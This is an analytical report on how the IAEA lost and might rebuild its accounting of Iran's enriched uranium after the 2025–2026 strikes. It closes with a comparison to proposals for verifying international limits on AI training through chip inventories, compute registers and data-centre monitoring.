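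Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60 percent uranium before the attacks. The other 8.0 kg is an estimate, based on what Iran had reported by 12 June and on how its plants had run in the past. This is about what the agency expected Fordow to produce in a week. Even if the estimate were wrong by half, the error would be a tenth of a significant quantity, so the balance for that day is reliable.

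The IAEA says it can provide no information on the current "size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile. Journalists often cite an older figure, 440.9 kg, as if it were current. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), for example, gives it as the stockpile that Iran "maintains". In March 2026 Grossi said the agency believed that a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was in the tunnels at Isfahan, Reuters reported. That is an inference, since no inspector has been inside the tunnels since the bombing.

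### The strikes and the Cairo agreement

Israel attacked Iran from 13 to 24 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The agency judges that the attacks affected seven facilities with nuclear material: the three established enrichment plants and four plants at Isfahan that convert uranium or make fuel. They also hit the unfinished reactor at Khondab, which had no nuclear material. Thirteen other facilities were undamaged, including the Bushehr power station and the research reactor in Tehran.

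The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran cited safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Grossi had told the board on 13 June that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities and cited resolutions by the agency's member states that call such attacks a violation of the UN Charter.

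At the end of July, the agency reminded Iran that a check on its highly enriched uranium was overdue. It asked for a special report on the enriched uranium and for new design information on the bombed plants. It also offered to discuss how inspectors could enter damaged sites while meeting Iran's security concerns.

Inspectors returned to Bushehr at the end of August. On 9 September Grossi and Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. It covered all of Iran's declared nuclear material and facilities, including the facilities Israel and the United States had bombed. Iran agreed to report on the bombed facilities and their uranium.

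Over the next two months, Iran let inspectors into undamaged sites only. They made ten visits in October and November, and had by then been to seven of the thirteen facilities. Iran also did not send the report. On 12 November 2025 the agency told its members that Iran had taken no steps to implement the agreement, according to Arms Control Today. Reuters' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025) describes the agency's concern about "the possible diversion of declared nuclear material". The agency had no evidence that Iran had diverted any, but it could no longer rule this out.

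### Snapback and the end of the Cairo agreement

Meanwhile, the deal's remaining UN framework was collapsing. On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany told the Security Council that Iran was in serious breach of the JCPOA. Under Resolution 2231, this notice meant that the earlier UN resolutions on Iran would take effect again after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

Russia or China can normally veto new sanctions, but under this procedure a single Western veto would have been enough to bring back the old ones. No veto was needed, because on 19 September a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only four of the nine votes it required. The six earlier resolutions returned on the night of 27 to 28 September. EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) describes their return as "approved by the UNSC", but strictly speaking the Council only failed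 to prevent it.

The restored resolutions require Iran to suspend enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water work, and call for the agency to verify that it has. Iran calls everything based on snapback "null and void". Iran, Russia and China argue that the three European governments had no right to use snapback because they had broken the deal themselves and skipped its procedure for settling disputes. On this view, the UN has not restricted Iran's enrichment since Resolution 2231 expired that October.

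The dispute over snapback affects what Iran may do with its uranium. Whichever side is right, the 1974 safeguards agreement requires Iran to account for all of it.

On 20 November the agency's board asked Grossi to report every quarter on the location, quantity, chemical form and enrichment level of Iran's uranium. The same day, Iran wrote that the Cairo agreement was "no longer valid". Iranian officials had already called the agreement void. Araghchi blamed the board's resolution for disrupting cooperation.

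Inspectors continued to visit undamaged facilities, and by mid-February 2026 they had been to each one at least once, except for a power station in the early stages of construction that contains no nuclear material.

### The war of 2026 and the talks over the stockpile

Grossi attended negotiations between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026 and advised both sides on verification. The two sides had scheduled technical talks in Vienna for the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency stopped its inspections for a second time.

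The agency found from satellite images that the attacks had damaged the entrance buildings of the Fuel Enrichment Plant at Natanz and severely damaged the heavy-water plant at Khondab. They also damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026).

Because of the new war, the agency lost most of the access it had regained. Inspectors returned to Bushehr in June and again in September, but to no other facility, including the laboratories and research reactors they had visited over the winter.

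In June the two governments agreed on an initial memorandum to end the war. It called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to US officials who read the draft to journalists (AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026)). Diluting means mixing it with uranium that contains less U-235. Bringing 440.9 kg from 60 percent down to 3.67 percent would take about 8.4 tonnes of natural uranium and produce about 8.8 tonnes of reactor-grade material. Making weapons-grade uranium from the diluted material would take about 13 times as much enrichment work as making it from the 60 percent material.

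The alternative to dilution is to ship the uranium abroad, which Iran refuses to do. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated this refusal. Either option would first require a reliable inventory. If Iran handed over 400 kg of the 440.9 kg for dilution, the missing 40.9 kg would be nearly a significant quantity, and the other side would want to know whether it was under rubble or in a hidden store.

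The memorandum did not bring lasting peace. When the board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September, American forces had just destroyed five Iranian oil tankers, and Iran had struck American targets in Jordan. Russia and China can veto new measures against Iran, so the referral was unlikely to reopen the plants. Later that month, Araghchi presented a plan in indirect talks with Steve Witkoff, the US envoy, and Pezeshkian told Fox News that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement (Arms Control Association).

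In November the highly enriched uranium and the inspectors' lack of access were still among the main obstacles, according to Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026). By 21 November the talks had stalled over the stockpile, and mediators warned that they could not rule out renewed fighting (Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026)). The latest report, Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026), was no more hopeful.

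The agency has lowered its immediate demands. In its report of 13 November, it still called full access urgent but also encouraged Iran to take "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. It hoped these steps could help the wider negotiations, but Iran wants an agreement first, with inspections as part of it.

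### Whether an attack suspends the duty to admit inspectors

In *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, Najafi (2025), Iran's ambassador to the agency, attributed the situation to the American and Israeli attacks. He said in September 2026 that granting safe access to the bombed plants was "materially impossible". Iran also told the agency in February that normal inspections were inconsistent with its "essential security considerations", and that removing the threat of attack would create the conditions for cooperation.

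This argument gained weight when the second war began. Iran was attacked even though it had admitted inspectors to a dozen undamaged facilities and Grossi had attended the negotiations two days earlier.

Grossi replied in a letter of 3 February 2026 that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the end of "perceived threats". The board took the same view in June, stating in a resolution that the safeguards agreement "cannot be unilaterally amended or suspended". The resolution passed by 21 votes to 3, with ten abstentions. On safety, the agency says it has no technical reason to stay away from the bombed plants and could resume work at short notice, according to Farrey.

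The danger to inspectors was a good reason to stop inspections in June 2025 and again in February 2026, but it is a weaker reason for withholding the special report, which Iran could write without sending anyone into a damaged tunnel. The agency even offered to examine the design of the new Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran.

A better reason for Iran not to report the locations of its enriched uranium is its fear that its enemies would use them to plan another air strike. Iran is still legally required to report them, but repeating that requirement is unlikely to produce the report while Iran expects more bombing.

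### The enrichment plant that nobody has inspected

Iran's fourth enrichment plant makes the missing uranium more worrying. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, hours after the board found the country non-compliant, and the bombing began before inspectors could visit.

The agency knows only that the plant is at Isfahan. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnel complex, though a senior diplomat told Reuters that the plant's location and condition remained unknown. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* also places it inside the mountain. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that attackers had hit the plant and the tunnel complex, which it mentioned separately, but did not say whether the plant had contained any uranium.

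Inspectors would normally begin with a design information examination, studying the operator's drawings and description of the plant to establish where it is, how many cascades Iran planned and where the gas would enter and leave. In a design information verification, they would then walk through the building and compare it with those documents to see how much of the plant existed. An empty hall would be little cause for concern, but with a few working cascades next to a store of 60 percent uranium, Iran could produce weapons-grade material without moving the uranium across the country.

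No public evidence shows that the plant can operate. Iranian officials say the country is no longer enriching uranium because the attacks damaged Natanz and Fordow. The agency cannot confirm this for any of the four plants, and it does not know how many centrifuges Iran still has.

The Institute for Science and International Security also suggests watching Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz, because it judges that Iran could use the site to make centrifuges or enrich uranium again.

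### What satellite images of the tunnels can show

On 6 February 2026 the agency told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. It asked to inspect the parts of the complex where four of the Isfahan plants had stored UF6 enriched to 20 and 60 percent. Iran replied that normal inspections were untenable.

The images are good evidence that people were working at the entrance. A series of them can show when someone blocked a tunnel with soil, cleared it or built a new road. But they cannot show what the vehicles were carrying, because trucks bringing concrete to reinforce a tunnel, removing rubble or taking uranium away would look much the same from above.

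The stock's small size makes this problem worse. As UF6, the 440.9 kg of uranium weighs about 654 kg and takes up about 130 litres when solid. A common small cylinder for highly enriched uranium holds about 25 kg of UF6. If Iran used cylinders of that size, the stock would fit into 27 of them, and one truck could carry them all.

A satellite also photographs a site only when it passes over, and clouds can hide the ground from an ordinary camera. A truck that arrives after one image and leaves before the next will appear in neither. Unchanged soil over every known entrance would be better evidence that the uranium was still inside, provided that Iran had not moved it before blocking the tunnels and that the tunnels had no other entrance.

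The same limits apply at Natanz and Fordow. The agency has seen activity at both but says it cannot confirm the purpose without access.

### How inspectors could rebuild the accounts

Iran would first have to submit the special report that Article 68 of its safeguards agreement requires "without delay" when an incident may have caused a loss of nuclear material, or has damaged containment so badly that someone could have removed the material. To be useful, the report would have to list every cylinder by number, with its weight, enrichment level, location and condition, and explain what had happened to any that were missing. Iran would also have to update the design information for each damaged plant, so that inspectors knew which rooms still existed and how to reach them.

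The inspectors would then look for the cylinders. If they found one with the right number and an unbroken agency seal, they could rely largely on the earlier measurement. They would have to measure the contents again if the seal was broken or the cylinder had been moved.

Inspectors could not verify the enriched uranium by weight alone. A cylinder with 25 kg of UF6 at 60 percent contains about 10.1 kg of U-235. If someone had replaced the gas with the same weight of 5 percent material, the cylinder would weigh the same but contain only about 0.8 kg of U-235. Inspectors can detect such a switch by measuring gamma rays through the cylinder wall, as the online monitor does through a pipe, and can send a sample to a laboratory for a more exact result.

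Inspectors would have to check all of the highly enriched material. Suppose Iran presented 27 cylinders and had secretly replaced the contents of three, diverting more than one significant quantity. If inspectors tested ten cylinders at random, they would have a 23 percent chance of missing all three.

The results would go into a balance:

unexplained uranium = stock on 13 June 2025 + later production − uranium found − documented losses

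If Iran's plants have stood idle since the attacks, they should have produced no more enriched uranium. Inspectors would have to verify that the plants were idle, using swipe samples, operating records and the condition of the cascades. A plant that had run in secret would change both the size and the composition of the stock, because making uranium enriched to 90 percent uses up uranium enriched to 60 percent.

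Uranium in intact cylinders would be fairly easy to measure. An error of half a percent on all 440.9 kg would be about 2 kg, a small fraction of a significant quantity. Uranium that had escaped from its cylinders would be much harder to measure.

If a bomb or a falling roof had broken a cylinder, the escaping UF6 would have left solid uranium compounds in the debris. To estimate the amount, inspectors would have to sample the debris and multiply the average concentration of uranium by the total mass. If 2,000 tonnes of rubble contained an average of 10 milligrams of uranium per kilogram, the total would be 20 kg. If the samples showed only that the average was between 5 and 20 milligrams per kilogram, the total could be anywhere from 10 to 40 kg. Ordinary rock also contains a few milligrams of uranium per kilogram, so a laboratory would have to measure the share of U-235 to tell how much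 came from the cylinders.

### Why some of the uranium may stay missing

A hypothetical inventory shows what this uncertainty would do to the result.

| | Uranium at up to 60 percent (kg) |
|---|---|
| Stock on 13 June 2025 | 440.9 |
| Found in intact cylinders | 360 |
| Recovered from damaged cylinders | 20 |
| Estimated to be in the rubble | 10 to 40 |
| Unexplained | 20.9 to 50.9 |

One significant quantity is about 42 kg of this material. In the example, inspectors would have found most of the stock but could not say whether the remainder was half a significant quantity or more than one. More samples would narrow the range, but only where inspectors could reach the debris.

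Inspectors might not reach all of the enriched uranium, because some cylinders may lie behind a collapsed tunnel that nobody can safely dig out. They could put seals and cameras on the entrances to detect any later removal, but this would not establish that the uranium was there when they arrived. Iran's records could list ten cylinders in that tunnel and might be accurate, but Iran has had plenty of time to move cylinders and write new records.

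Bombing also gives a state a plausible excuse for missing uranium. The operator of an ordinary plant would struggle to explain how 42 kg of highly enriched uranium had vanished, but after an air strike Iran could say that the explosion had scattered it. The claim might be true, and inspectors could test it by checking whether the debris contained enough uranium. They would have little to test if Iran had already cleared away the rubble, as it did at Lavisan-Shian two decades earlier.

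The agency has faced a smaller version of this problem in Iran before. It still cannot account for all of the undeclared uranium metal from Iran's experiments in the 1990s, but the amount was so small that governments could tolerate the gap. If some of the 60 percent stock also remains unaccounted for, the missing uranium could be enough for a weapon. The parties to any new agreement would have to decide how much unexplained uranium they would accept.

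## What the case suggests for monitoring AI training sites

Several researchers have proposed international agreements to limit the training of the most advanced AI systems, and most of these proposals draw on nuclear inspection. In training, computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. Training the most advanced systems takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips made in very few factories. The proposals therefore treat chips much as the IAEA treated uranium and centrifuges in Iran. No such agreement exists yet, so this section compares a monitoring system that ran for years with untested proposals.

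### What the proposals take from nuclear inspection

The early work was mostly historical. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed non-proliferation treaties, American and Russian arms limits, and nuclear test bans. In each group, the strongest monitoring system had no known major failure to detect a violation. Baker called the procurement channel the JCPOA's "one novel monitoring mechanism" and found that the deal otherwise mostly applied standard methods more often or at more types of site.

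That mechanism is a discouraging precedent because so few states used it. Baker's review also measures whether monitoring caught violations, but Iran ended the monitoring by withdrawing its consent. Baker acknowledges in a footnote that the special agreements with Iran and North Korea were "abandoned, often openly".

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) uses Iran as a case of non-compliance and concludes, among other things, that sharing a technology's benefits encourages states to join an agreement. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect secret training or secret data centres. Some, such as satellite images and customs records, need no permission from the suspected state. Inspections do, and other methods depend on rules about how companies design chips. The paper also lists ways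 to evade detection, such as putting a data centre inside a power plant to hide its electricity use.

Later proposals are more specific. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. The draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to place in a monitored facility any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

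*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Uppsala University, 2026) is a statistical analysis of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. Inspectors from international institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom states sent to each other. The article recommends continuous monitoring as the main safeguard for AI, with on-site inspection as a backstop.

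These figures show how common remote monitoring is, but not how long it lasts in a dispute. In Iran, continuous monitoring ended first, and ordinary inspections outlasted it by more than four years.

### Comparing the instruments

The pairings in this table are inferences from the Iranian record and the AI proposals.

| In Iran | Nearest equivalent for AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Online enrichment monitor | Power meters and network taps | They show how much the chips compute, but not how dangerous the result is |
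| Inventory of rotors and bellows | Inventory of AI chips | Few firms make the chips, but millions are already in use |
| Sealed camera recordings | Tamper-evident computer logs | The logs may reveal far more about the host's secrets |
| Ban on weapon design work | Limits on AI research | Neither needs much equipment, but AI research has far more legitimate uses |

The enrichment monitor could work because the JCPOA limited a physical property of the gas. A limit on AI training would apply to the amount of computation, which inspectors would have to estimate. Wasil and colleagues suggest using a site's electricity consumption, but warn that this may reveal only large violations. Electricity use also doesn't show whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one.

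*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method closer to nuclear material accounting. A data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do, inspectors check the register, and the operator shows that too little chip time is left for a forbidden training run.

The draft treaty's limit shows how complete the register would have to be. At half its top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, an H100 would need about 560,000 hours to perform 10²⁴ operations. A site with 10,000 such chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so its register would have to account for more than 92 percent of them. With 100,000 chips, the register would have to account for more than 99 percent.

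Inspectors could check the register by re-running a random sample of the declared work. If they re-ran 300 equal portions and every one matched, they could be 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of the total was false. But at the larger site, 1 percent is the output of 1,000 chips, enough to exceed the limit in about 23 days. Large uranium plants pose the same problem, because a small percentage error can amount to enough material for a bomb.

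Scher and Thiergart also suggest restricting the cables that connect chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast connections within the group but only a slow one to the outside. The group could still run a model to answer questions, but it could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run. Inspectors would have to make sure nobody changed the cables, the way Iran changed the pipes at Fordow.

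*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world, the closest parallel to a monitor on a pipe. This would produce raw evidence of how the operator used the chips, and inspectors would still have to check that evidence. Like the monitor at Natanz, it would miss anything that took another route.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose combining six layers of monitoring so that one could compensate for another's weaknesses. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. Scher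 and Thiergart likewise say most of the methods they studied need years of development. The enrichment monitor, by contrast, had a working predecessor more than 20 years before it went to Natanz.

Chip inventories would be easier to check against outside records than Iran's rotor counts were. Iran made its own rotors, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled nuclear dual-use good. If monitoring of chips lapsed, inspectors could compare the records of companies in several countries, whereas most of the records that could have filled the gap in Iran were Iran's own.

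The main difficulty is finding chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and concluded that the search for hidden chips would fail first. They cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner but linked only 15 percent of them to a specific building. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden site just below that size would need only about one in 2,000 of the world's leading AI chips.

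A full inventory also needs a body with the authority to demand it. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, rates the feasibility of mandatory hardware lists as low for now because no such body exists.

Chips could also report where they are. A chip answers a signal from a server at a known location, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests trying such methods in export controls before a treaty depends on them.

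### Where the comparison fails

Inspectors who lose track of a cylinder of uranium can still weigh it years later if they can reach it, and the amount of uranium cannot grow in the meantime. A secret training run produces a set of model weights, which anyone with access can copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a single portable drive. If inspectors found one copy, they would not know how many others existed.

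AI training also leaves nothing like the uranium particles at Varamin, and Baker sees no obvious substitute for sampling for such traces. But running a large model for many users takes many chips, which inspectors could look for. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests testing a company's declared models for unexplained gains in ability, which might be a sign of secret research.

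Time is a bigger problem for monitoring AI training than it was in Iran. The JCPOA's limits were meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. The next table shows how long different clusters would take to exceed the draft treaty's limit, again assuming they run at half speed.

| H100 chips | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|
| 16 | about 4 years |
| 1,000 | about 23 days |
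| 10,000 | about 56 hours |
| 100,000 | less than 6 hours |

The draft deliberately sets a low limit. A training run a hundred times the limit would take 100,000 chips about 23 days, still less than the month in which the IAEA aims to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that keeping the chips makes a quick breakout from the agreement too easy. Destroying the chips and their factories might add a decade to the time needed to break out, but it would also end the uses of AI that the draft is meant to preserve.

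Enrichment has civilian uses too, but inspectors can measure the difference between reactor fuel and bomb material. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that an AI data centre can train medical models and cyberweapons on the same chips. The number of operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

A limit based on computing also goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in just over four years, and its developer would no longer need approval. The JCPOA, by contrast, could set limits for 15 years because a bomb needs uranium about as enriched today as it did in 1945.

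The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well, which raises the same difficulty as the JCPOA's ban on weapon design work. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known technique can reliably detect so little computing power, so Scher's 28 proposed checks include whistleblower rewards, interviews and automated reviews of computer code. Testing ideas at full scale still takes many chips, which would expose some of the work.

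The parties would be different too. Iran was one state under sanctions, and the governments it faced could restore any they lifted. The main parties to an AI agreement would be the United States and China, and nobody could put comparable pressure on either. In the draft treaty, both sit on a council that approves challenge inspections, and the council needs consensus for its proactive decisions. If that rule is read literally, each could block an inspection of its own sites, whereas under the JCPOA five votes out of eight could override Iran.

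Unlike the monitoring of Iran, monitoring between two great powers would be mutual. Iran had no access to American plants to lose when it switched off the cameras, but a government that expelled AI inspectors could expect to lose its own access to the other side's training sites. This suggests, though it is an inference, that an AI agreement could be more stable than the JCPOA in this respect, as long as both sides valued what they learned.

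### The sceptics' case

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a 2025 proposal for monitoring chips and data centres, calls the IAEA's system "a vital role model". Sceptics object that the agency's success depends on things AI lacks. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but AI capabilities "have no equivalent". It also cites Iran as a case where consequences came long after the violations.

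Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that any data showing whether a state is complying also reveal how fast it can bring chips into use and which sites do military work. The state fears this exposure, so it restricts what inspectors see. The other side becomes less certain and asks for more access, which increases the state's fear. Better analysis software doesn't solve the problem, because it extracts more secrets from the same data. In 1963 Moscow offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while Washington wanted seven. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements.

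The dispute over whether inspection data could guide air strikes on Iran fits this pattern. Daley also warns that detecting a forbidden run after someone has copied the model provides "information, not a warning". The sealed recordings in Iran had the same weakness.

Still, Daley does not conclude that monitoring is useless, and proposes that the United States and China notify each other of large training runs without limiting them. Daley calls the nuclear comparison "methodological, not strategic". Nuclear arms control sometimes depended on both sides accepting that they were vulnerable. A country that expected a lasting advantage from being first in AI would have less reason to accept monitoring.

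Another objection is that good monitoring does not settle a conflict. Miles Brundage, a co-author of the six-layer study, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* during the strikes of June 2025. He points out that hardly anyone doubted the agency's main findings, yet "bombs are still falling". He still supports a similar agency for AI and thinks chips are easier to track than nuclear supplies, but he expects disputes over details that inspectors cannot easily check, such as whether a company has switched off a safety feature.

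*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that an AI agency, like the IAEA, would work by consent and could not enforce its findings on its own.

The sceptics are right that the Iranian case helps little in judging what an AI model can do. It is more useful for questions that do not depend on the technology, such as what happens to monitoring when governments fall out.

### Design choices

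The options below come mostly from the AI proposals. Weighing them against the Iranian record is inference.

**Tying monitoring to benefits.** Belfield proposes letting countries import advanced chips only if they accept monitoring. This gives a government a reason to admit inspectors, but the government could use the monitoring as leverage if the benefit is withdrawn, as Iran did after the United States ended its sanctions relief.

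Chips might be a more durable incentive than sanctions relief, because an importer needs new ones every few years. But the incentive would work better on smaller countries than on the United States or China, which has chip factories of its own. Scher and Thiergart also note that shared export controls would be hard to protect against a member that later decided to break the agreement.

Schiff (2026) suggests in *Reconstructing Iran's Nuclear Baseline* that a new deal with Iran should release the first financial relief in stages, as inspectors reach bombed sites and verify the uranium. An AI agreement could likewise supply chips in stages, as inspections progress. It could also require monitoring to continue for a fixed period after any party withdrew, so that a dispute over benefits would not immediately leave the other parties without information.

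**Where to keep the data.** The camera recordings stayed in Iran, so Iran could have destroyed them. AI companies would resist sending full logs abroad, and Daley warns that future software may extract secrets from old data.

A compromise would be to keep the logs at the data centre and send inspectors only a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file but cannot in practice be used to reconstruct it. Inspectors could then prove that a log was genuine, but they could not recover one that the host had deleted.

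The agreement would therefore have to treat a missing log as a violation in itself. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation. The 2021 understanding with Iran instead accepted erasure in advance.

**What happens after a gap.** Iran could keep making centrifuge parts during the monitoring gap at Karaj. An AI agreement could require the operator to switch off the affected chips until monitoring resumed. Koopmanschap and Barten include this step for cases where inspectors cannot otherwise be sure what the chips are doing. Compliance would be fairly easy to check, because idle chips draw little power and switched-off chips draw none. The deadline would have to be hours or a few days, since Grossi's three to four weeks would be far too long for a site with 10,000 chips.

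Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual computing activity to trigger inspections automatically, because governments have been reluctant to accuse a state with a powerful ally. The JCPOA's 24-day access procedure apparently went unused, and according to Scher, no state has used its right to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An automatic trigger would remove the need for an accusation, but inspectors would still need the host to let them in.

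**Updating the rules.** One government's objection left the JCPOA's procurement channel with outdated control lists. Under the draft AI treaty, the head of the technical body could change the computing limits immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change. This would handle a sudden advance better than the Iranian arrangement did, but either government could still block a lasting change.

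Monitoring in Iran had overlapping legal bases, and inspections under the binding safeguards agreement outlasted the JCPOA's extra monitoring. The Arms Control Association's *The Trump Administration Must Prioritize Verification in Iran Talks* therefore treats a return to the safeguards agreement as non-negotiable but leaves some harder checks for later.

AI has no comparable agreement to fall back on. Belfield would start with national laws that require companies to report large training runs and submit to audits, then have an international agency check how governments apply those laws. If the international agreement collapsed, companies would still have to give their records to their own governments, although foreign inspectors might no longer see them. A separate treaty on basic declarations and inspections could preserve some foreign access if a more ambitious deal failed.
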